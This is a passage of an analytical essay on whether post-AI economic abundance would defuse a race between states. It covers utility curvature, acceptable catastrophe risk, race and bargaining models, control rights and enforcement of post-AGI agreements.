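A strictly logarithmic utility function is no guide here, because it rules out accepting any risk of ruin. People do accept small risks of death, for example when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay, and economists use such choices to put a finite value on survival. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from a typical American figure of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or about $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

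In the utility formula used so far, today's holdings have a utility of zero. Adding 6 to it gives a scale on which ruin counts as 0 and life today as 6:

u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Suppose A can have half of the total for certain, or make a bid for 90% that succeeds unless it ends in ruin. The highest chance of ruin that A should accept is

1 − u(G) / u(1.8G)

The table gives this limit for several curvatures (own calculations).

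| Curvature | G = 1.5 | G = 1,000 | G = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| 1.26 | 7.1% | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.006% | 0.000006% |

With logarithmic utility, the larger share always adds 0.588 to A's utility, but A has more to lose as the total grows. A year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption today and about 13 times after a thousandfold expansion. With γ = 2, where extra consumption soon adds almost nothing, it is worth about 7,000 times a year's consumption after the same expansion. With linear utility, survival for its own sake hardly matters once the total is large, and A would accept almost an even chance of ruin to get the larger share.

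The figure of 6 is rough, but the results for a large expansion don't depend on it much. At G = 1,000, the logarithmic limit would be 5.6% if life today counted as 3, and 3.0% if it counted as 12. The scale doesn't work for poor countries, however. With γ = 2, it implies that a life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, and people on that income plainly don't see their lives that way.

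The table also assumes that A always wins if it survives. Suppose instead that a losing bid leaves A with a tenth of the total and B with the rest. With logarithmic utility, A then needs a better than 73% chance of winning for the bid to be worthwhile, even if it carries no risk of ruin. With γ = 2, A needs 90%. These thresholds are the same for any G, so abundance changes only how much risk of ruin A should accept when its chance of winning exceeds them. With logarithmic utility and a thousandfold expansion, the most A should accept is 4.4% if it always wins when it survives, and 2.8% if it has a 90% chance of winning.

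### Risk for AI and risk for more of it

Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept to have advanced AI at all. In the simpler of two models, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With logarithmic utility, that point comes after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. With γ = 2, it comes after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

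The logarithmic result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to five, which is below the present value of a year of life, so society should never start using AI. Jones chose both risk figures for illustration.

The second model has a single risk at the start, followed by growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk is 35% when the curvature γ is just above 1, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. When γ is 2, even immediate infinite consumption raises that limit only to 7.1%.

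The scale used above gives a comparable limit for choosing between today's holdings and half of an enlarged total (own calculations).

| Curvature | G = 1.5 | G = 1,000 | G = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 54% | 70% |
| 1.26 | 6.0% | 35% | 38% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 14% | 14% |

The 14% for γ = 2 is twice Jones's 7.1% because Jones assumes the economy would keep growing at 2% a year without AI, so refusing AI means giving up less.

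If the total grows by half, a state with logarithmic utility should accept slightly more risk to get 90% of it instead of half than to get the AI gains in the first place. If the total grows a thousandfold, it should accept only about a twelfth as much risk for the larger share as for the gains themselves. So a government can consistently think that AI is worth a large risk but that racing for a larger share of it isn't worth a small one. A government can easily lose this distinction if it believes that no agreement is possible and that it must race to have AI, because it will then judge the race by the limits in the second table. If an agreement is available, the first table applies.

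Jones finds that even cautious societies should accept a lot of danger from AI if it also halves the death rate. Cutting that rate from 1% a year to 0.5% raises the limit for γ = 2 from 4.9% to 29%, because longer life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. This is another reason to want AI, but hardly a reason to want a larger share of it, since two countries can use the same cure. It could be a reason to hurry, because each year's delay in halving the death rate would lead to the deaths of about 0.5% of the population. Jones's models treat the death of a tenth of the people as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, so by that measure it would be acceptable to add up to half a percentage point of extinction risk to avoid a year's delay. As Jones acknowledges, many people would give extinction more weight, which would lower the figure.

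### Models of the race

A state seldom gets to choose between a guaranteed half and a gamble, because it has to guess what its rival will do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal model of this problem for AI. Each of n teams has some capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, so taking fewer precautions helps a team win. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The paper calls e enmity. The higher it is, the more a team minds losing, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

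Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such chance is worth s × e, since winning matters only if the AI turns out to be safe. The cost is ε times the team's chance of winning, which is 1/n. The two balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams raise it to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

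If all teams know one another's capabilities, the danger for two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 rises from 50% to 67%. A leader that knows the size of its lead can be careful when it is far ahead, but it cuts safety to stay in front when its rival is close behind.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses carries no such risk but gives up speed. Winning safely is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, so a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W. C is the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against the value of a safe win, and everyone bears it. Depending on these numbers and on how far one state leads, the two can find themselves in one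 of four situations:

- *Safe Harmony*: each does best to pause, whatever the other does.
- *Trust*: each does best to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races.
- *Preemption*: each does best to race, whatever the other does.
- *Subversion*: the leader does best to pause, and the laggard does best to race.

Subversion needs a sizeable gap between the leader and the laggard. Suppose that the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, that the winner takes everything (W = 1), and that small differences in capability strongly affect who wins. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then imply that the leader should pause even against a racing rival once C is above 1.35, while the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.56. The laggard gains most from cutting corners because it would probably lose a careful contest.

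Capability can matter less because nobody is sure what it takes to build a superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues find that this uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which states pause. In a related result from a model of military technology, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely (*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, 2024).

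### What a larger surplus does to the race

Both W and C are measured relative to the value of winning, so they change as the prize grows. Suppose the winner takes 90% of the total, the loser keeps 10%, and both measure their gains from today's position. With logarithmic utility, raising G from 10 to 1,000 lowers W from 0.76 to 0.29, which should weaken the incentive to race. But it also lowers C from 2.1 to 0.8, because catastrophe is smaller relative to what the winner stands to gain, and that should strengthen the incentive.

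The net effect depends on the ratio W/(1 + C), because W and C matter only through this ratio in every threshold that Roussel and colleagues derive. Armstrong and colleagues call this ratio enmity. It is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and ruin. On the scale used here, it equals (u(1.8G) − u(0.2G)) / u(1.8G).

If two states are equally capable and capability has the same strong effect as in the Subversion example, a mutual pause is stable when the ratio is below 0.39. Below 0.10, pausing is a state's best choice even if the other races. The table shows where the two states fall relative to these thresholds (own calculations).

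| Curvature | Ratio, G = 1.5 | Situation | Ratio, G = 1,000 | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | Trust | 0.89 | Preemption |
| 1 | 0.31 | Trust | 0.16 | Trust |
| 1.26 | 0.33 | Trust | 0.05 | Safe Harmony |
| 2 | 0.45 | Preemption | 0.0006 | Safe Harmony |

With γ = 2, abundance removes the incentive to race, as Drexler hopes. In the small expansion, the loser ends up poorer than today, and fear of losing drives both states to race. In the large one, even the loser is far richer than today, so neither has a reason to hurry. With linear utility, abundance makes matters worse, because trust would have been enough to prevent a race in the small expansion but is not enough in the large one. Two states with logarithmic utility stay in the Trust situation, where whether they race depends on what each expects of the other, until the expansion reaches about 3.5 million-fold.

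These results hold only if the loser keeps its tenth. If the winner can take everything, or rule the loser, losing is close to ruin, and the ratio approaches 1 whatever the size of the surplus.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race too dangerous to enter. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system able to defeat every army is also the most dangerous one to lose control of, and whoever did control it could overpower the rest of their own country. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because the lead disappears if rivals can steal the technology, and they have more reason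 to attack if they can't.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

The models disagree mainly because restraint means different things in them. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one state still builds superintelligence when both pause, only more carefully. Each of two equally matched states then has a 50% chance of losing. If losing is as bad as ruin, I calculate from their formulas that such a state would accept nearly a 50% chance of catastrophe to avoid it. For Katzke and Futerman, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so neither state has to fear losing.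 A treaty that only slows the race leaves much of this fear in place, unless it also settles what the loser will get.

Fear can also make a state accept risks that it would never take for a larger share. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, with results it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, whatever the size of the surplus.

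### When high stakes help

Larger prizes don't always make races worse, so abundance can matter through more than how fast utility tapers off. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a case where higher stakes make a deal easier. Two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and nobody knows which discovery will be transformative. The first state to make it gains in every later period, and the other loses. Ordinary discoveries bring profits along the way, and each period of research risks an accident that hurts both.

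The leader can offer to share its older discoveries if the laggard stops its research, and either can go back to racing if the other cheats. The laggard accepts if it is too far behind to have much hope of winning. The leader keeps sharing only if the laggard is close enough to worry it, or if accidents are harmful enough that it wants the laggard to stop regardless. When ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable, a deal may therefore require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a deal works only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one the laggard would rather race, and at three the leader would rather stop sharing. When they make losing a quarter as bad, no gap works, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share its discoveries to avoid one.

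A larger surplus would probably also make ordinary discoveries more valuable, which has the opposite effect. If they are valuable enough, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it falls, and the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager find that above a certain value, no gap between the two allows a deal. So even in their model, abundance helps only if it adds more to the stakes of the final breakthrough than to the profits from earlier discoveries.

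Stafford and Trager compare the bargain with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up seeking them and got help with civilian nuclear energy. The first American and Soviet drafts offered no such help, but the superpowers added it after other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade. A deal like this works because the laggard can still threaten to race. It therefore gives every laggard a reason to invest in that threat before the talks begin, even though abundance was supposed to make such investment pointless.

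### Would the weaker side give way?

Drexler expects greed to provoke opposition, but abundance also gives the weaker side more to lose by resisting. On the scale with ruin at 0 and with γ = 2, B should accept at most a 42% risk of ruin to get half of the total instead of a tenth when the total grows by half. After a thousandfold expansion, B should accept at most a 0.06% risk. With logarithmic utility, the limit falls from 25% to 12.5%.

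B's limit is still higher than A's in every case, about nine times higher with γ = 2. If both had to keep raising the danger until one backed down, A should back down first. But A may be able to move first, for instance by taking the larger share and leaving B to decide whether to fight over it. B then faces nearly all the blame for any war and has a 200-fold gain to protect, so a greedy state that expects this has little to fear.

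Experiments with the ultimatum game offer a rough test. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. People often reject small offers when the sums are small. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues (2011) used much larger sums than earlier researchers and designed the experiment so that proposers would make many low offers. They ran the game in villages in north-east India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest of which was worth most of a year's work. As the stakes rose, people became less likely to reject the same percentage offer, and rejection rates approached zero.

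According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), notes on the study, only one of the 24 responders at the highest stakes rejected the offer. As the stakes rose, proposers offered smaller shares but more money. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* reports that in an earlier experiment in Indonesia, with stakes of three times the average participant's monthly spending, responders also became more willing to accept a given percentage, while proposers hardly changed what they offered. Other studies conflict on whether proposers take advantage of high stakes, according to Larney, Rotella and Barclay in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*.

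The Indian result weakens one of the earlier reasons to expect resistance. In the fairness model behind Nunnari and Pozzi's estimates, B rejects any offer below about 24% of the total, however large the total is, but the villagers evidently had no such fixed threshold.

One rejection in 24 is 4.2%. A proposer whose offer is rejected loses only the gains, so the relevant limits on the risk of failure are those for a failed bid that returns A to today's holdings. After a thousandfold expansion, they are 7.8% for logarithmic utility, 2.7% for γ = 1.26 and 0.04% for γ = 2. If states rejected greedy offers as rarely as the villagers did, a state with logarithmic utility should make one, but a state with either higher value of γ should not. If a rejection meant ruin, the logarithmic limit would be 4.4%, close to the observed rate. A sample of 24 is too small to tell which is higher, since the true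 rate could easily be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%.

States also have reasons to refuse that the villagers lacked. A villager could accept a tenth of the money and never deal with the proposer again, but a state that accepts a tenth still has to fear that its richer neighbour will try to take the rest. Its leaders must also defend the deal in public, and giving way once may invite further demands. I think the experiments show that a large enough offer can overcome resentment of its unfairness, but they are much weaker evidence about fear, which is probably the stronger motive between states.

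### Danger without resistance

Even a rival that would give way doesn't make racing safe, because the hurried training run comes before the rival decides whether to resist.

B's willingness to give way would help if A could count on it early. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is far ahead takes full precautions, and the leader could slow down if its rival dropped out. But B may want AI regardless of any dispute over shares. A state that hopes to grow a thousandfold by building AI at home will keep building it, and A will still have a close rival.

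The relevant risk is the amount that racing adds to the risk of careful development. If even careful development carries a 10% chance of ruin, then after a thousandfold expansion a state with logarithmic utility should accept a total risk of up to 13.9% to get the larger share. With γ = 1.26 the limit is 10.9%, and with γ = 2 it is barely above 10%. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk with racing, which exceeds all three limits, but nobody has measured how much of the danger comes from haste. If hurrying by a few months added only half a percentage point, racing would still be worthwhile for a state with γ = 1.26.

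The racing state also counts only its own losses. With logarithmic utility and a thousandfold expansion, four extra percentage points of risk lower A's expected utility by about 0.52, a little less than the 0.588 it gains from the larger share. They lower B's expected utility by another 0.52, and if A succeeds, B's share also falls from half of the total to a tenth, which reduces its utility by a further 1.6. If B races as well, the extra risks add up, but only one of them can get the larger share.

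## Control rights

All the calculations so far assumed that a party keeps whatever the deal gives it. But a state that accepts half of a thousandfold expansion may find ten years later that its rival has most of the data centres and the stronger army, and wants to renegotiate the division. A party can have a large share of resources but few *control rights*, meaning little power to decide later how those resources are used and divided.

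### What the contract leaves open

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, worked out this distinction for firms. It would cost too much to write a contract that covers everything that might happen, so they distinguish the specific rights a contract lists from the residual rights, which are all the others. Owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, and the book sells so well that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the owner of the press decides. The run will probably go ahead whoever owns the press, because the two can strike a new bargain. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, and will therefore get more of the profit.

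An AI treaty would leave far more undecided than a printing contract. Suppose it splits 100,000 units evenly but doesn't mention solar power stations in orbit, which later yield another 900,000. If neither state can build them without the other's consent, their fallbacks are equal and each ends up with 500,000 units. If state A controls the launch sites and can build alone, it can end up with 950,000 while B stays at 50,000. With logarithmic utility, A's sole control over this one decision would then raise its utility by 0.64 and lower B's by 2.30, compared with requiring both states' consent.

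Grossman and Hart also explain that a firm that buys another cannot commit to interfering only when this would be useful, because residual rights are the powers that nobody could describe in advance. A dominant state that promises to use its superiority only against real dangers has the same difficulty, so its promise is worth little. Courts protect the printer's press, but a control right between states lasts only as long as its holder can defend it.

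### The price of an insecure share

Suppose A and B each have 1 unit today and agree to split the total evenly after a thousandfold expansion, which gives each of them 1,000. With logarithmic utility, A gains ln 1,000, or 6.91. A 10% chance that B will later take all of A's gains, leaving it with 1 unit, lowers A's expected utility by 0.69. Raising A's share from 50% to 90% would add 0.59. So A should prefer a secure 50% share to a 90% share with this risk, and should give up more to remove the risk than to get the larger share.

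The table compares the two for several curvatures after a thousandfold expansion (own calculations). The last two columns show how much of today's resources A would give up for each if it weighted the present and future equally.

| Curvature | Gain from 90% instead of half | Cost of the 10% risk | Expansion above which the risk costs more | Most A would pay for the larger share | Most A would pay to remove the risk |
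|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 99.9 | none | everything | everything |
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.691 | 357-fold | 44% | 50% |
| 1.26 | 0.090 | 0.321 | 30-fold | 9% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.100 | 5.4-fold | 0.04% | 9% |

With logarithmic utility, the loss from the risk keeps growing with the expansion, reaching 1.38 at a millionfold increase, while the larger share is still worth 0.588. With γ = 2, the loss never exceeds 0.1, but the larger share becomes almost worthless, so security matters even more by comparison. Only parties whose utility is close to linear would prefer the larger share.

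So abundance makes an extra share less important and whatever protects a share more important. This is a problem for the argument from abundance, because a state can protect its share by gaining power over its rival. A state with γ = 2 would spend almost nothing to get more than half the total, but it would spend 9% of today's resources to ensure its rival could never take its half. If it spends those resources on missiles or a lead in AI, the rival sees the same threat investment that a greedy state would make.

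A 10% risk is also easy to reach. A yearly risk of 1% adds up to 10% in ten and a half years, and the parties would presumably want to keep their shares for much longer.

### Bargaining over power

Land can be a source of power as well as wealth, because a state can use captured territory to support a larger army. Computing power is similar, since the chips that run factories can also train military AI. When parties bargain over resources like these, each concession leaves the side that made it weaker in the next negotiation.

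Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that divide a territory anew in each period. One state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, and the loser is eliminated. Fearon shows that the states never fight if a small piece of land changes the military odds only slightly, even though each concession brings further demands. In each period, the proposer can find a demand so small that its rival would rather accept than fight.

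Suppose each state starts with half of the land, and a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. War would cost the responding state a year's income from the whole territory, and each year counts 95% as much as the one before. Fearon's formulas then imply that the proposer demands 0.25% of all the land every year, so the other state disappears after 200 years. If land had no effect on the odds, the proposer would demand 5% in the first year and nothing after that. The responding state thus gives up less in the first year when land affects power, but the demands continue until it has no land left.

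The outcome differs if the odds of winning are more or less sensitive to resources. If each extra percentage point of land adds only half a point to a state's chance of winning, which Fearon calls defence dominance, the division settles at 60/40 in the proposer's favour from almost any starting point. If it adds two points (offence dominance), the responding state disappears after about 70 years. The proposer itself shrinks to almost nothing if it starts with less than 45% of the land, because it then has to keep conceding land to a stronger rival. Similar patterns appear under other bargaining procedures, as long as either side can choose to fight in any period.

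A larger prize would not change any of these paths if the cost of war grew with it. Two states could therefore agree to divide a thousandfold expansion evenly, never fight, and still end up with one of them owning everything.

### Promises that a stronger side cannot make

War breaks out in Fearon's model if a small concession greatly shifts the odds of winning, as when a state gives up its own bank of a river that protects its capital. Both sides would be better off if the stronger state could credibly promise not to exploit the crossing, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise. The weaker state may therefore prefer to fight before giving up its bank.

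*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains three kinds of war by the same mechanism. In each, one side is about to become stronger and would have to promise its rival future payments to avoid war, but it would no longer want to make them once it was stronger. The shift in power may come from faster economic growth, from a concession, or from the advantage of striking first, since a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack.

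If the states are patient and have linear utility, Powell's threshold is the same in all three cases. If war destroys a fraction d of what they are disputing, they fight when the shift in the chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d). The shift must exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth, and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. If war destroys half, no shift is large enough. As in Skaperdas's condition for war, the size of the prize doesn't matter by itself.

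The commitment problem depends on what the stronger side will want. A state with γ = 2 that already has 1,000 units gains only 0.0005 in utility by doubling them, so it has almost no reason to break its promise to get more resources. The problem would nearly vanish if its rival could be sure of this, but the rival would have to know what the state's leaders want and what their successors will want in thirty years.

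Powell's account of the 1930s shows how hard this is. After Germany annexed Austria, a senior official in the British Foreign Office thought Hitler might expand eastwards, but would not necessarily do so. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to satisfy him. When Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. The 10% in the earlier example could be the chance that a rival, or a later government of the same country, turns out to be this kind of adversary.

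### An agreement before anyone knows who will win

Two states might avoid the problem by making a deal while neither knows which will become stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through such a deal between the United States and China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks.) In its example, each controls 10 units today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can take nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

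If both have even chances and logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth no more to either than a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000. Both would accept it as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. This limit depends strongly on the curvature of utility. It rises to 98% with γ = 1.26 and 99.99% with γ = 2, but falls to 50% with linear utility (own calculations).

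Forethought also argues that the states should not wait to make a deal. The gain from a deal is the total minus the guaranteed amounts that would satisfy both sides. It is 9,800 units when the odds are even, 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance, and 879 when it has a 99% chance. If the odds are even today but news next year will make one side or the other a 90% favourite, waiting for the news reduces the gain from 9,800 units to 6,016. The side that is behind has more reason to hurry than the leader, but it can offer the leader a larger share in return for an early agreement.

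These figures also show how much a weakening state might tolerate before it fights. At even odds, B values the contest at 100 units. Suppose B waits and A's chance rises to 80%. If they then split the gain from avoiding a contest evenly, B gets 4,211 units, so it has no reason to fight now. But if A can dictate the terms, it has to leave B only 6.3 units, and B would have done better to fight while the odds were even. So risk aversion prevents an early war only if the weaker side keeps some bargaining power. Once the weaker side has lost that power, risk aversion also leads it to accept very bad terms.

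An early agreement on shares doesn't by itself give B any such power. Forethought acknowledges that a state that becomes confident of taking most of the resources has a strong reason to defect, and that threats to its reputation would no longer deter it. If A defected, B would still hold a signed claim to 5,000 units, but A would control everything that gave the claim value.

### Whether a lead would last

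Much depends on whether an early lead in AI would shrink or grow. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI spreads through the economy faster, wide use provides experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. But technology also spreads to the follower, and the leader cannot expand its capital instantly. In thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, typically either the follower caught up or even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage.

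Dominance can arise without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because use and reinvestment can be enough. The follower can delay or prevent this slower dominance, but an intelligence explosion is hard to stop once it is under way. In both cases, the follower's efforts achieve more while the gap is small. The model leaves out failures to control AI and assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely, so it does not estimate how likely either is.

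Sytsma's result gives the follower a reason to act before it knows whether the leader's lead will last. At the start, a lead that would close by itself looks much the same as one that will last. A decisive economic advantage also depends on relative size, so a follower could fall ever further behind while becoming hundreds of times richer than today. By Drexler's reasoning, the follower should be content with that, unless the leader's larger economy also gives the leader the power to take the follower's share.

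*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. The report, written by the former national security official Jacob Stokes and published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides US-Chinese competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one alone has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable. A government would then have no clear sign that a rival's lead had become permanent, and might act on a guess.

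CNAS recommends that the United States open diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also that it run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks a state that has fallen behind might sabotage the leader's systems, and that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. An earlier CNAS article (2025) attributes both the AI race and calls for military pre-emption to fear of a permanent advantage.

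Some want to secure a lead anyway. In a paper on competition up to 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that this would help them engage Chinese experts on AI safety. How China would see such a lead depends on what it could do with it. If both economies doubled every year, one that was two years ahead would be four times as large. If the chance of winning a war equalled a state's share of resources, the leader would win with a chance of 80%, and with logarithmic utility it would still prefer Forethought's even split to a contest. But if small advantages counted for as much as Hwang estimated for the Second World War, a lead of little more than a year would take the leader past 92%. (A lead in AI capability need not be a lead of the same length in output, so these are only illustrations.)

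### Strong defences

Drexler relies on good defences to make unequal shares safe. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* says such defences are economically and technologically possible but doesn't argue for this. It calls for further investigation, because Paretotopian outcomes depend on such defences being possible.

Such defences don't need to be very reliable to deter an attacker that wants only resources. Suppose each party has 1 unit today and the total grows to 2,000. A successful attack captures everything, and a failed one leaves the attacker with 1 unit. The table shows how often an attack must fail for the attacker to be better off leaving its neighbour alone (own calculations). In the last column, the attacker also believes that if it holds back, there is a 10% chance that its neighbour will later reduce it to 1 unit.

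| Curvature | Even split | 90/10, richer side attacks | 90/10, poorer side attacks | Even split, attacker afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 55% |
| 1 | 9% | 1.4% | 30% | 18% |
| 1.26 | 3% | 0.4% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.006% | 0.5% | 10% |

With γ = 2, a defence that stopped one attack in 2,000 would be enough to deter a greedy neighbour with an even share, but it would have to stop one in ten to deter a frightened one. Defences must therefore protect both sides, and both must know they are protected, because a secret defence would not reduce the neighbour's fear.

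The richer side is easier to deter because it has less left to win. But unequal divisions tend not to last when defences are strong in Fearon's sense, because extra land then adds little to a state's strength. The poorer state is strong for its size and can demand more, so the division moves towards equality. Drexler's stable inequality depends on technology that makes an attack likely to fail whichever side launches it, and Fearon notes that such an advantage widens the range of divisions that could endure.

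Defences would also have to stop small losses. A state whose defences make conquest hopeless may still not think a quarter of a percent is worth fighting over, and Fearon's 200 years consist entirely of such small losses. Finally, defences would have to work against weapons that nobody has invented yet, when the attacker may have better AI than the defender for inventing them.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), at RAND, propose a similar US policy, which they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of trying to win an all-out race. This could reduce the fear of a rival's lead without requiring a treaty. But the adversary may see work on countering its forces as preparation for an attack.

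Cold War treaties relied on nearly the opposite idea. Forethought points out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences, so each side stayed vulnerable to the other's retaliation and had less reason to attack. Kokotajlo's proposal to let each side destroy the other's new data centres works in the same way. It is hard to combine with Drexler's proposal, because a good shield on one side blocks the other's retaliation.

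### Shared or divided control

The parties could instead build one AI together. One commenter on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post that summarises the Forethought paper, prefers a joint superintelligence to dividing the universe into two camps. Each country would have some influence over the joint superintelligence's decisions. Two camps could still threaten each other, go to war, or waste resources in a scramble for space. With a single AI, there would be no separate deal to enforce.

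Forethought sees more value in keeping two systems. If a single ruler could impose narrow values on everyone, nobody could leave. Two systems would also allow comparison, competition and trade between people with different moral views. Another commenter would rather the two countries agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely.

Even with a joint AI, someone still has to decide the cases its designers did not foresee, so residual rights remain. If each state can veto decisions, each can threaten a veto to get a better deal, and the bargaining over threats continues inside the joint project. If the AI decides for itself, both states depend on what they built into it. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests in the same discussion that an early deal could set out only general principles and leave wiser actors to interpret them fairly. This would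 suit parties who don't yet know what they will want, but it would give the interpreters nearly all the control rights.

The argument from abundance holds only if neither state could capture a shared system. Forethought notes that an enforcer strong enough to be credible has always been the most valuable target for capture, but thinks AI might change this because the parties could design an AI enforcer's motives together and make them hard to tamper with. Both states would have to be able to check the motives and the protections against tampering before handing over power, since they could not easily take it back.

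### Making promises hold

Forethought discusses several ways rival powers could bind themselves, and is more hopeful than not, though unsure. The most familiar is to grow in step. Each side keeps roughly to an agreed balance and retaliates against small violations, as the superpowers did when they limited their nuclear arsenals and checked compliance by satellite and inspection. This works if each side can see what the other is building, each values future cooperation, and no single violation is enough to win. By Powell's reasoning, the parties don't need to stop growing, only to prevent large shifts in the balance of power between them. A rising state could also offer to give up some of the chips or robots that would make it stronger. Its rival can trust this more readily than a promise not to use them.

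Secrecy is the main danger, because a state may find it easy to hide a buildup of the technology it needs to break away. Inspectors would have to detect violations before they become decisive, and a fast-growing AI economy would leave them little time.

A treaty could also cover only the next twenty years or so and then be renegotiated. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, when its signatories would know more about the value of what they were dividing. But renegotiated terms will reflect each side's strength at the time, so both have reason to race to invest in threats as the expiry date approaches.

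Advanced AI might let states make promises that governments have never been able to make. Two states that sign a treaty could each give its terms to an AI system that would damage that state if it defected, and let the other state inspect the system. Verification is still the weak point, because each state must be sure that the other's system will do what the other claims.

According to the logarithmic row of the table, such arrangements would have to give any attempt to break away from an even split about a 9% chance of failing if the stronger side were only greedy, and about twice that chance if it also feared its rival. No arrangement can meet even the lower figure if one side can become strong enough to be certain of success.

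## Relative position

Even if defences prevented any state from taking another's share, a state might still object to a deal that leaves its neighbour nine times richer, because it wants to be first or wants things that only the highest bidder can have. A thousandfold increase in total wealth does little to settle a dispute over first place, since only one state can hold it.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

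The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it exactly. His examples include Old Master paintings, seafront land and leadership jobs. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. The economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind, such as a fancy diamond or a good school.

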